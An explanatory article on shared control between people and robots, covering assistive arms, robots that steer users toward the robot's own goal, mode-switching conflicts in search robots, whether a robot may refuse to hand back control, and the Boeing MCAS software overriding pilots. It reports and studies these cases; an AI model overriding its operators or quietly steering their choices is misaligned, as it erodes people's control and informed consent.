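As α rises, the user first loses speed and then control of direction. Above 0.5, even a full push can't move the hand left. But when the robot's guess is right, the user can ease off the joystick while the robot brings the hand to the cup and turns the wrist. At low values of α, the robot gives up more control than the user. It follows the user's clumsy approach even if its sensors have located the handle precisely and its own plan would have produced a firmer grasp.

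Designers therefore usually raise α as the robot becomes more confident. One measure, which Javdani and colleagues took from earlier work by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, uses the distance d between the hand and the nearest target:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

If D is 20 centimetres, confidence is zero until the hand comes within 20 centimetres of a target, so the user has to do the first part of the reach alone. Confidence reaches 0.75 at 5 centimetres.

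Blending can also fail when both plans are good, as with the compromise between two routes round a pillar. If a vase stands between the hand and the cups, the user might steer round it to the left at 10 centimetres per second while the robot plans to pass it on the right at the same speed. With α at 0.5, the hand goes straight into the vase. If the hand needs at least 6 centimetres per second of sideways movement to clear the vase, it will hit it at any α between 0.2 and 0.8. Javdani and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Trautman with the objection that the system combines two decisions without evaluating the resulting action. They propose that the robot instead take the user's command as given and choose its own action in light of it.

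### Helping before the goal is clear

Their other complaint is that blending usually provides no help until the robot has a confident guess about the user's goal. The robot could often help earlier, because some movements are useful whichever goal the user has. If both cups are ahead of the hand, moving it forward brings it closer to either one.

The robot can find such movements by estimating how long the task would still take after each one, separately for each goal, and averaging the results according to its belief. With made-up times for the two cups:

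| Next movement | Time left, left cup | Time left, right cup | Average at 50% belief in left cup | Average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Left | 3 s | 7 s | 5 s | 3.4 s |
| Right | 7 s | 3 s | 5 s | 6.6 s |

At 50 per cent the robot moves forward, and once its belief in the left cup passes 75 per cent it turns left. In general, it chooses the action a that minimises

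Σ P(g) × Q(g, a)

where P(g) is the belief in goal g and Q(g, a) is the expected remaining cost if g is the true goal and the robot takes action a.

Javdani and colleagues call this hindsight optimisation. An exact solution would account for everything the robot might learn later, which is impractical to calculate for an arm that can move continuously. Their shortcut assumes that the robot will learn the true goal at the next step. This is fast enough to update the arm's movement 50 times a second, but the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues think this suits assistance because users keep supplying information anyway and get frustrated when a machine keeps questioning them. When the hand is exactly between the two cups, no movement helps with both, so the robot waits for the user.

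### Faster, but with less control

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in two experiments. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation, but they felt less in control. They also tended to prefer blending, though the difference was not significant. One participant found hindsight optimisation a little faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

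In the second, harder task, 23 able-bodied people used a two-axis joystick with three modes to position a fork above one of three bites of food. They tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite for them. The analysis included data from 22 participants.

Blending gave these users little help because the robot lacked a confident guess about their goal 69 per cent of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the required confidence, and by then users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downward. With hindsight optimisation, they succeeded more often and finished faster than with either blending or direct control. Eight users never switched modes. The autonomous robot was faster still, but many users disliked having no choice of food, and one did not get the marshmallow they wanted.

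People felt less in control with each increase in assistance, from direct control through blending and hindsight optimisation to full autonomy. Yet they ranked hindsight optimisation above blending. On this harder task, getting help at the right moment evidently mattered more to them than feeling in control. The experiments didn't test the problem with the vase, because the robot's cost function included only distance to the targets, not collisions.

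Aronson and Short attribute the loss of control to the robot's own contribution, which in open space always steers toward a weighted average of the goals on its list. With two cups, it pulls the hand toward a point on the line between them, and the user's input changes only which point. They compare this to driving a car while controlling its speed only through cruise control. If the user wants a spoon that isn't on the list, the robot can't help and pulls the hand toward the cups. Javdani's robot arm also carried out the user's command, so people could push against the help, and some did. But when the camera misjudged the position of a bite, the robot kept dragging the fork back to the wrong place.

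### Users with spinal cord injuries

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, studied people who might need such an arm. An earlier account of the work, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010), describes ten people with spinal cord injuries who trained with a robot arm once a week for three weeks. They used it to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves. One group clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it by itself, while the other steered the arm manually.

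The automatic group worked faster and with fewer commands, but rated the device's effect on their lives at an average of 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3, against 2.19 in the manual group. With only ten people in two groups, this doesn't establish that users prefer manual control, but it gives designers reason to doubt that better performance necessarily brings more satisfaction. In interviews, users saw the benefit of automation but liked being in charge.

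Both groups chose which object to fetch, so the automatic group gave up only the choice of how to move the arm. The automatic group was also less forgiving of extra clicks, which were strongly associated with lower satisfaction in that group (a correlation of −0.90) but only weakly in the manual group (−0.30). Javdani and colleagues saw something similar in the feeding experiment. Five of the eight people who failed with the autonomous robot blamed its algorithm, but only two of the 19 who failed under direct control commented on their own performance.

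One response is to let users choose how much help they get. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, including four with spinal cord injuries, adjust a robot arm's assistance themselves. All of them settled on an amount of help. The designer then doesn't have to decide how each user should weigh speed against control.

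### When the robot disagrees with the user

All these methods treat the user's goal as correct. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) object that people sometimes choose badly, for example by reaching for a bottle too heavy for the arm or gripping one where it will slip. Their robot tries to steer the user toward the better option and gives way if the user insists.

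To do this, it estimates the person's adaptability, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot head for it. The possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five start out equally likely and the person sticks to their own goal after one disagreement, Bayes' rule lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17.

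In the experiment, the robot's scoring system gave 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for the other, and deducted 0.32 for each step of disagreement. The one-point difference between the goals was therefore equal to about three steps of disagreement. Roughly speaking, a person with an adaptability of 0.5 takes two steps to agree with the robot, which loses 0.64 points, so the robot should persist. A person with an adaptability of 0.25 takes four steps, which loses 1.28 points, so the robot should yield.

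In this design, the user influences the robot only through the deduction for disagreement. The joystick informs the robot rather than moving the arm directly, so without the deduction the robot would ignore it. The designers' choice of 0.32 sets how much the user's wishes count. In simulations, completely stubborn users still sometimes got the robot's choice. They began by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot recognised their stubbornness, it was already close to its own goal.

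Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people who used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. The researchers asked each person which bottle to take first, then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as better. Each person worked with only one type of robot and did the task three times.

- With the mutually adapting robot, 12 of 16 people switched to its bottle at least once, and nine of them did so in the final trial.
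- With a robot that simply followed the user's preference, only two of 17 switched.
- A third robot always went for its own bottle and ignored the user.

People trusted the adapting robot significantly more than the one that ignored them. Its average trust rating was 3.94 out of 5, not significantly different from that of the robot that always complied, although a moderate difference could have gone undetected in groups this small. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which summarizes this line of research, reports the same pattern in carrying and navigation tasks, where mutual adaptation improved the team's performance over one-way adaptation and trust was comparable.

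The gain in performance comes partly from the scoring. The bottles stood symmetrically, and the robot's choice was better only because the researchers had assigned it an extra point. The experiment shows that a robot can change people's choices without losing their trust. But since nothing about the bottles themselves made the robot's choice better, it can't show that people switch because they recognise a better strategy.

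### New methods since 2025

Small, short studies are still the norm. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 papers published in three leading robotics venues from 2020 to 2024. Assistive robotics was the most common application, with 49 papers. Blending remained popular, appearing in 32 papers, and 22 papers inferred goals or intentions. But 41 papers had fewer than two participants, which usually means they had no formal user study. The rest had a median of ten participants, and most of their experiments lasted less than an hour.

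The survey also describes a move toward generative AI. Some systems learn from demonstrations what a joystick's two axes should control at each stage of a task, so that one push might tilt a cup and another might lift it. Others treat the user's command as a noisy version of a skilled movement and correct it with a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by removing noise. Language models first appeared in the surveyed papers in 2024, when three papers used them, mostly to set high-level tasks or infer what the user wants. Hagenow and colleagues consider robots that run on generative models still too brittle for safety-critical work and want them to detect when to request help.

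*A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, November 2025) describes a wheeled robot for jobs such as search and rescue that helps with the whole route rather than individual movements. The robot knows the final destination, but only the operator, watching through its camera, can identify the stops to make on the way. When the operator steers off the planned path, the robot predicts a cone-shaped area, the "intention domain", where they probably want to go next. It plans a path through that area and then on to the destination. Because the cone can point anywhere on the map, the robot doesn't need a list of possible stops, which eases the problem of a goal missing from the list.

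The operator can stop steering as soon as the new route suits them. In a test with ten people and a real robot, this approach cut steering time by 60.4 per cent compared with direct control. The saving over a simpler form of shared control was only 10.1 per cent, so most of the benefit came from sharing control in any form. The robot also kept 13.2 per cent further from obstacles than under direct control.

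*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that infers the goal from the operator's joystick and gaze, then sets the robot's share of control according to the entropy of its belief. The entropy is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain, and the robot's share is 1 minus the entropy. For the two cups, the share would be 0 at the start, 0.19 at a belief of 75 per cent, 0.53 at 90 per cent and 0.78 after the third push.

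This share changes smoothly, and the user regains control when the system is unsure of the goal. Unlike hindsight optimisation, the method offers no help while all the goals are equally likely, even if one movement would suit them all. Gaze data helps shorten that period. With six possible items in a container, the system took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90 per cent confidence.

### Feeling in control and being in control

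Genua and colleagues compared their method with two others. Twenty people used a game controller to pick three items from the container in a set order. One alternative left the operator in full control until the hand was near a target specified in advance, and then took over. The other pulled the hand toward several items at once, with a strength that depended on their distance.

| Method | Robot's average share | Time per item | Joystick input | "I felt I was in control" (1–7) |
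|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share set by entropy | 0.68 | 4.4 s | 19.7 | 5.65 |
| Takes over near the target | 0.23 | 11.2 s | 49.8 | 5.80 |
| Pulls toward several items | not defined | 24.7 s | 108.1 | 3.10 |

People felt about equally in control with the first two methods, although the robot's share was roughly three times as large in one as in the other. The ratio is approximate because the two shares come from different formulas. With the third method, people did by far the most steering and felt least in control. Their ratings of control followed their ratings of predictability, which were 6.35 for both of the first two methods and 2.80 for the third. People seem to feel in control when the arm does what they expect, regardless of how much of the steering they do.

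Engineers can adjust how much people feel that an assisted action is their own. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) describes a device called Wired Muscle that stimulates the forearm electrically to help someone catch a falling ruler. If it acts before the person has noticed the ruler falling, they don't feel that the catch was their own. Kasahara and colleagues therefore delayed the device's response so that people still react faster than they could alone but feel that they made the catch themselves.

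This raises the serious objection that a robot adapting to people could steer them while they feel in control. Genua's participants weren't steered this way, since the researchers had told them which items to pick and the robot helped them do so. In the bottle experiment, the robot did change people's choices, yet they gave it an average of 3.91 out of 5 on a collaboration scale that included its responsiveness and whether they and the robot had agreed on the goals.

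In defence of Nikolaidis and colleagues, their participants knew that the robot might not follow their commands. All but one of those who switched bottles gave reasons connected with the robot's behaviour, so they were aware of its influence. Participants could also usually get their way by persisting. But relying on persistence protects stubborn people better than accommodating ones and, as with the stand-up aid, puts frail users at a disadvantage.

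Asking people whether they felt in control can't show whether they were, because a person who has adopted the robot's goal sees the arm go where they now want it. The bottle experiment had a better check, because the researchers recorded each person's choice before the robot moved and could count how many ended up with something else. Designers could also measure how many pushes a user needs to reach the other cup once the robot has selected one, which is the number Aronson and Short calculated.

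Which choice the robot influences also matters. Most people who want a drink don't mind if the robot corrects their grip on the cup, since that is only a means. They have more reason to object if it changes what they drink. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea, whose owner gradually settles for coffee more often. The robot obeys every request, so there is no disagreement to record, and the change could take months to appear.

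## Passing control of a remote robot back and forth

The user of an assistive arm can usually see the arm and what it is reaching for, but the operator of a search robot may have only a camera picture, which dust, darkness or a weak radio link can spoil. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes the difficulties operators faced in two disasters. At the World Trade Center in 2001, exhausted operators with little sensor information made mistakes. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, plant workers in hazmat suits drove robots for hours after only brief training. Those robots had some autonomous abilities, but the people in charge didn't trust these abilities enough to use them.

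In Chiou and colleagues' system, the operator either drives the robot with a joypad or clicks a destination on a map and lets the robot drive there. In this form of traded control, the operator gives up the choice of path and speed while the robot drives, but can study the pictures or brief a rescue team. While the operator drives, the robot's planner does not affect the route, but the team gains a person's judgement about matters such as whether a victim is alive. Chiou and colleagues use the term "variable autonomy" for systems in which human and robot trade control by switching between modes like these.

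### Who may switch modes

In a human-initiative system, only the operator can change the mode. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator can switch modes at any time by pressing a joypad button. In a mixed-initiative system, the robot's software can switch modes too. A robot that only blends its commands with the operator's, or brakes before a wall, isn't mixed-initiative in this sense because it can't change who is driving.

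The argument for letting the robot switch is that an operator who is too busy to drive well may also be too busy to notice that they are driving badly. In experiments modelled on disaster response, Chiou and colleagues found that people navigated better with human-initiative control than with teleoperation alone. In a simulated arena, people using mixed-initiative control drove better than with human-initiative control, did better at a second task that involved mentally rotating objects, and had a lower workload.

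Operators switch modes partly for reasons that are hard for software to detect. Some prefer one mode and keep going back to it. Others anticipate trouble, for example by taking over when noise appears in the robot's sensor readings, before its driving gets worse. Operators also switch when progress is already poor, which is the only reason Chiou and colleagues' software can recognise.

It does so by comparing the robot's speed with an ideal. A planning program knows the destination and the floor plan but ignores unexpected obstacles, and it continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving along the best path. The shortfall is the "motion error". Because brief stops are normal, the software smooths the error over time:

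smoothed error = 0.06 × current error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

If the robot stands still when it should be moving, the error counts as 0.1 metres per second, the maximum, because the robot can't change its speed by more than that at once. Starting from zero, the smoothed error reaches 0.027 after five updates and 0.046 after ten. After 20 updates, it passes 0.07, the level at which the error counts as large.

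Chiou and colleagues chose these settings by replaying runs in which only the operator could switch control and finding the values that best predicted when operators had switched. But a version that used 0.07 as a simple cut-off switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version grades the error as small, medium or large, with overlapping boundaries, and switches only when the error is large. It never switches while the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving may be backing out of trouble.

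### Fighting over the mode

The motion error is a good measure of the operator's performance only if the operator is trying to reach the destination by the best path. If the operator leaves the path to look at a victim, the robot stops making progress and the error rises just as it would if the operator had fallen asleep. The software switches to autonomous driving, and the robot turns away from the victim. When the operator switches back, the error is still high, so the software takes over again.

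Researchers call this a conflict for control, and Chiou and colleagues encountered it when they moved from simulation to a real robot. Unlike in the tug-of-war over the heavy object, only one partner controls the robot at a time, and the two disagree about whose turn it is. Chiou and colleagues had designed their system on the assumption that the operator would willingly hand over control whenever the software took the initiative, and that whoever received control could fix the problem. Both assumptions fail when the operator has a good reason for leaving the path.

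One remedy is to give the software more information about the operator. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a system that still uses the motion error, but also estimates the operator's attention from their head position and infers which goal they are driving towards. Seven rules, organised by how critical the situation is, then determine whether to switch control.

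The extra information helps distinguish cases that look the same to the older system. An operator who faces the screen and steers steadily towards a side room has probably changed the plan, so taking over would create a conflict over control. If the operator has turned away while the robot drifts off its path, they may need the help.

In the experiment, 13 people drove a simulated robot through a disaster-response and inspection scenario, and the researchers compared the new system with the one that relied on motion error. The new system led to fewer conflicts for control, fewer collisions and more efficient switching. This is good evidence that many conflicts come from missing information rather than deep disagreement about who should drive. But head position is only a rough guide to attention. An operator may look away from the screen to tell a colleague what the robot has found, and a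 tired operator may stare at the screen without taking it in.

### Negotiating against a deadline

Another remedy is to let the partners settle the dispute before anyone switches. In 2017, Owan and colleagues proposed a procedure in which human and robot seek each other's consent to a change of control within a time limit. If they can't agree in time, priorities fixed in advance decide who gets control. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, Rothfuß's thesis, replaces the fixed priorities with time-based concession. Each partner begins by demanding the option it likes best and accepts less as the deadline approaches:

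demand at time t = value of best option × (1 − (t/T)^(1/ε))

T is the deadline, and ε is the concession rate. If ε is 1, a partner's demand falls linearly. If ε is above 1, the partner makes most of its concessions early, and if ε is below 1, it makes most of them late. A partner accepts the other's option once its own demand has dropped to the value it places on that option.

Suppose an operator and a robot have four seconds to agree on a mode. Each values its preferred mode at 1 and the other mode at 0.5. Their demands fall as follows:

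| Time | Early yielder (ε = 2) | Late yielder (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 s | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 2 s | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 3 s | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 4 s | 0 | 0 |

The early yielder accepts the other mode after one second. The late yielder would have waited 2.8 seconds before yielding, so it gets the mode it prefers, although both care equally about the outcome. As with the moving destinations in the Karlsruhe simulation, a partner gains influence by conceding slowly.

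A partner also holds out longer when it has more to lose. In the search-robot version, the robot scores the current mode at 1 minus the motion error, which it first converts to a scale from 0 to 1, and always scores the other mode at 0.8. If the operator is driving and the error is 0.7, the operator's driving scores 0.3, so autonomous driving is ahead by 0.5, as in the example. The robot yields after this time:

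time until the robot yields = T × (difference between the scores)^ε

The difference can't exceed 0.8, so the robot always yields before the deadline. An operator who never yields therefore wins every dispute, but may wait almost four seconds. Rothfuß recommends that automation always concede in the end, and notes that this also fits the legal requirements of the time.

### A search with and without negotiation

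Rothfuß tested the method with Chiou's group in Birmingham. Ten experienced robot operators each drove twice through a simulated search area, once with the older system, which switches control without negotiating, and once with the negotiating one. Their main job was to reach the far end quickly without hitting anything. In two places they also had to leave the path to inspect a victim and three red balls nearby, which the robot's software had no data on. Elsewhere, the researchers either added noise to the robot's sensors or had the operator sum three-digit numbers, each for 15 seconds.

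| Average per run | Simple switching | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 238.4 s | 231.4 s |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Conflicts or negotiations | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.7 | 38.8 |

The drop in collisions is the most convincing result. Seven of the ten operators had fewer collisions with negotiation, and none had more. With simple switching, 12 of the 18 collisions happened during a conflict for control, while only one of the eight with negotiation happened during a negotiation. People who are competing for control have little attention left for obstacles. The difference in time is too small to mean much, since three operators were slower with negotiation.

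The partners still disagreed about seven times per run, so negotiation mostly changed how disagreements ended. Eight of the ten operators found simple switching more intrusive than negotiation. But at least four wanted control immediately when they asked for it, and negotiation only when the robot asked. Another operator wanted the robot to recognize that the search for the balls was deliberate, so that they didn't have to keep arguing the point. The hierarchical framework tries to provide this recognition, and designers could combine it with negotiation so that the robot starts fewer negotiations and still conducts the rest civilly.

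### Letting the robot lead

Researchers had seen fights of this kind well before these systems. In the early 2000s, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory built a robot that tried to free itself whenever it got stuck. Video from a preliminary experiment showed operators becoming confused and struggling with the robot for control, so the researchers had it ask permission before trying to free itself. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) then compared two ways of dividing the driving. In the human-led mode, the person drove and the robot intervened only to prevent collisions. In the robot-led mode, the robot drove and briefly yielded whenever the person moved the joystick.

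The first experiment took place at a public science exposition with 107 visitors, whose ages ranged from 3 to 78 and averaged 14. None had driven such a robot before, and they had no chance to practise. They had one minute to find five objects, including two mannequins and a mock bomb. People found 2.87 objects on average when the robot led and 2.35 when they led.

Bruemmer and colleagues wondered whether the robot had done better only because the person was overloaded, having to drive, search and keep track of the map at once. In a later experiment, they divided these jobs among teams of six, with two driving, two navigating and two operating the camera. The 120 participants, mostly school students, had to find three mannequins in a maze. When the robot led, teams averaged 467 seconds and 16.8 attempts to steer into obstacles, compared with 641 seconds and 25.1 attempts when the driver led.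 Some drivers refused their teammates' directions because they thought the robot chose better paths.

These results count against the idea that a robot should take the lead only when its operator is overworked or the radio link fails. However, the participants were novices, and an experienced rescuer might search in ways that a robot looking for open floor would not. Each person also used only one mode, so the experiments can't show what happens when control passes back and forth.

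Another Idaho experiment tested a map as a way around the poor video link. Sixty-four visitors to a science centre had three minutes to explore a maze in the human-led mode. Half had good live video, and the other half had a three-dimensional map that the robot drew as it moved. Both groups explored about equally well, but those with the map moved the joystick less and steered into obstacles less often (11.0 times against 14.3). The map interface needed only 64,000 bits per second, against 3 million for the video alone, so it could work in bunkers and collapsed buildings where video can't get through.

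A more recent study is less favourable to elaborate sharing. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compares two ways of driving a telepresence robot, which lets someone move around a distant place and look through its camera. In traded control, the robot drives itself until the user presses a button to take over. In shared control, the user's joystick continuously influences the robot's own driving. The outcomes were similar. Abbink and colleagues had found this kind of direct comparison missing in 2018.

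### Knowing who is driving

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about who controls what. For example, an operator may release the joystick expecting the robot to stop, but the robot is in autonomous mode and keeps going. It can be as dangerous for each party to expect the other to act, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns may happen when a transfer of control is ambiguous. The paper recommends that the system record who had control, when this changed, and whether the recipient actually took over.

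Bruemmer and colleagues noticed a related problem at doorways. The door frame leaves the camera's view before the robot has cleared it, so an operator who already sees the next room may think the robot is through. If the robot then stops to avoid hitting the frame, it seems to be disobeying for no reason. The operator knows who is driving but can't tell why the robot overrode the command. The three-dimensional map helps because it shows the space as the robot's software represents it.

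Designers can have robots announce mode changes. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that robots notify their operators of mode changes in safety-critical operations. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of two-armed teleoperation with 30 participants, the handles give a tactile cue when the robot intervenes, so operators can notice without looking away from their work. The older switching system in Rothfuß's experiment used the alarm that aircraft sound when the autopilot disconnects, a spoken message and an on-screen notice. Such announcements can correct an operator's false belief about who is driving, but they can't settle a disagreement about who should drive, and that system's operators still fought with it.

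*Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) proposes displaying in the workspace itself how control is currently shared between the person and the robot. Extended reality covers headsets and similar devices that place computer images in a person's surroundings or in a virtual scene. The display would show whether the robot is acting autonomously, waiting for approval, following a limit the user has set, having its path adjusted directly, or moving cautiously because its sensing is uncertain. It would also show how a new command would change the robot's plan.

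In one of their scenarios, an operator supervises several distant robot arms. The operator looks at an object and says "move this to the left bin". Before anything moves, the display marks the selected object, the arm that will move it, and the path the arm will take. The operator can correct a mistake, drag the path elsewhere, or take over the arm. If several people work with the robots, the display also shows who may command each robot.

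The July 2026 proposal is conceptual and reports no experiment. Grubert and colleagues accept that an ordinary screen can also indicate a mode, and think extended reality is most useful when information belongs to a particular place or when people can't keep glancing at a separate display. Those conditions fit supervising several arms better than driving one search robot. Grubert and colleagues also warn against filling the workspace with planning graphics, a real risk given that one of Rothfuß's operators found a much simpler negotiation display too complex. Another danger, over a poor link, is that a label or path appears in the right place on an out-of-date picture.

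### May a robot refuse to return control?

The best reason to let the robot refuse to hand over control is that the operator may know less than the robot about the next few seconds. This is true of the operator at the doorway, and of one whose video arrives two seconds late and who steers away from a hole the robot has already passed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the ability to take over protects little if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it. Giving such an operator control just because they pressed a button could cause an accident.

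However, a robot that can refuse will base its refusals on its own estimate of how things are going, which is least reliable when the operator has information the robot lacks. In Rothfuß's experiment, a robot with the power to refuse could have driven away from the victims and kept going. The researchers had also placed boxes that the operator could see on camera but the robot's sensors couldn't detect, and a refusal near one of these would have protected nobody.

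The Idaho robot blocked dangerous movements without withholding control from the operator. In the human-led mode, it slowed down and stopped about two inches from an obstacle, whatever speed the operator commanded, and the joystick vibrated if the operator kept pushing that way. The operator could still drive in every other direction. The full system also had a purely manual mode for jobs that require contact, such as pushing a door open or shifting a chair. The operator therefore lost one dangerous option at a time, could feel which one, and could get it back by switching to manual mode. This restriction is narrower than keeping the operator out altogether, and easier to defend. The case for cars that suppress a driver's steering just before a collision rests on the same argument, though the driver may have no time to reverse the decision.

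A robot also has good reason to keep control until an operator is ready to take over. If the operator has left the desk or the link has failed, switching to manual control leaves nobody driving. The robot can instead stop and wait for the operator to confirm, which delays the transfer without denying it. Returning control to the robot needs a rule as well. After an emergency stop, the *Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* requires the human to authorise the restart, so the robot can't resume just because it calculates that the danger has passed.

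Recent theoretical work mostly leaves the power to override with the human. *Flip-Team* (2026) models a robot that works independently while a supervisor may take over at any time. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) also takes into account how likely the supervisor is to do so. Reduced to single numbers, its rule leaves the robot in control as long as:

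extra cost of leaving the robot in control < H/p

H is a switching cost that the designers set, and p is the operator's propensity to override. If H is 2 and p is 0.5, the operator takes over once the robot's control is 4 units worse than their own would be. If fatigue or excessive trust lowers p to 0.1, the operator doesn't take over until the robot's control is 20 units worse. The operator has the same formal authority in both cases but uses it much later in the second.

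Researchers can measure how late real operators intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a simulated tunnel search in which the robot runs into planned difficulties. The robot's movements are prerecorded, so every operator sees the same run until they step in, and the researchers can compare when novices and experts intervene. The researchers also ask whether people, especially novices, would prefer a robot that requests help to one they have to watch.

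A request for help gives an operator who is slow to respond a better chance to step in, provided the robot can wait for the answer. A search robot on level ground usually can, because it can stop while the operator and the AI decide who should drive. A robot on a steep slope or in strong radiation may be damaged if it stands still, and an aircraft can't stop at all, so either the operator or the AI has to keep control while they disagree.

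## How Boeing 737 MAX software overrode its pilots

On 29 October 2018, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 struggled for control of part of their aircraft's tail against software that nobody had told them about. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew lost a similar struggle, and 157 people died. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with the same software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The main account of the first crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators.

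### What the software was for

Pilots raise or lower a 737's nose with two kinds of surface on the tail. They move the elevators by pulling or pushing the control column. The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing in front of the elevators, pivots through about 17 degrees. Pilots adjust, or "trim", it with electric switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. If the stabiliser is too far out of position, the elevators can't make up for it.

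The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in tight turns and near a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. MCAS compensated by tilting the stabiliser to push the nose down, so pilots had to pull harder. KNKT adds that MCAS made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch. In exchange for this familiar handling, pilots gave up some control of the stabiliser, but only in conditions that airliners rarely encounter.

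MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It activated when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, exceeded a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit that depended on speed. Boeing first set this limit at 0.6 degrees, then raised it to 2.5 degrees for low speeds after flight tests. The full 2.5-degree movement took just over nine seconds.

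Two vanes, one on each side of the fuselage, measure the angle of attack. The MAX has two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. One faulty vane could therefore activate MCAS even while the other measured the angle correctly.

### Why it kept activating

Pilots could interrupt MCAS at any time with their trim switches. Boeing assumed they would hold the switch until the aircraft was fully back in trim, so MCAS reset when they let go. Even a brief press therefore allowed MCAS to tilt the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, if the vane still showed a high angle.

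If MCAS tilts the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees before letting go, the stabiliser moves 1 degree further out of position with each round. After three rounds it is 3 degrees out of position, and it can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level.

KNKT identified three ways pilots could counter MCAS: leave the trim switches alone so that MCAS did not reset, hold the switches long enough to undo each stabiliser movement completely, or use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS had no reason to try the first. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back.

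### What pilots had been told

Boeing told airline pilots nothing about MCAS before the first crash. In 2016 it proposed leaving the system out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences between the MAX and the earlier 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS ran in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that an existing procedure covered any malfunction. This argument depended on pilots recognising a malfunction in a system they didn't know about, although leaving minor functions out of a manual can be sensible because pilots already have plenty to learn.

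In its safety analysis, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and then trim the aircraft fully. Its simulator tests covered an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees but not one of 2.5 degrees. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each movement.

Boeing therefore classed unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category that allows up to one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The next category, "hazardous", allows one in ten million. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours before the accident. With two vanes per aircraft, that is one failure per million vane-hours, which is acceptable for a "major" failure but not for a "hazardous" one. An estimate based on one failure is very rough, but Boeing also had records of 25 stall warnings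 during or shortly after take-off in other 737s over 17 years. Faulty angle-of-attack readings caused most of them, so Boeing could have foreseen the problem.

Boeing intended every MAX to display a cockpit message, "AOA DISAGREE", when the two vanes gave different angles. Because of a software error, the message appeared only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 per cent of airlines had bought it, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

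### Lion Air Flight 610

The left angle-of-attack vane on Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft left the runway, this false reading set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. The two pilots' instruments soon showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain flew while the first officer handled the radio and checklists.

At 06:22:33, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS tilted the stabiliser for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds but used the trim switch only after the stabiliser had stopped moving. He also called for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them disabled MCAS, though neither pilot could have known it would. About two and a half minutes later, the flaps retracted again, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS became active again.

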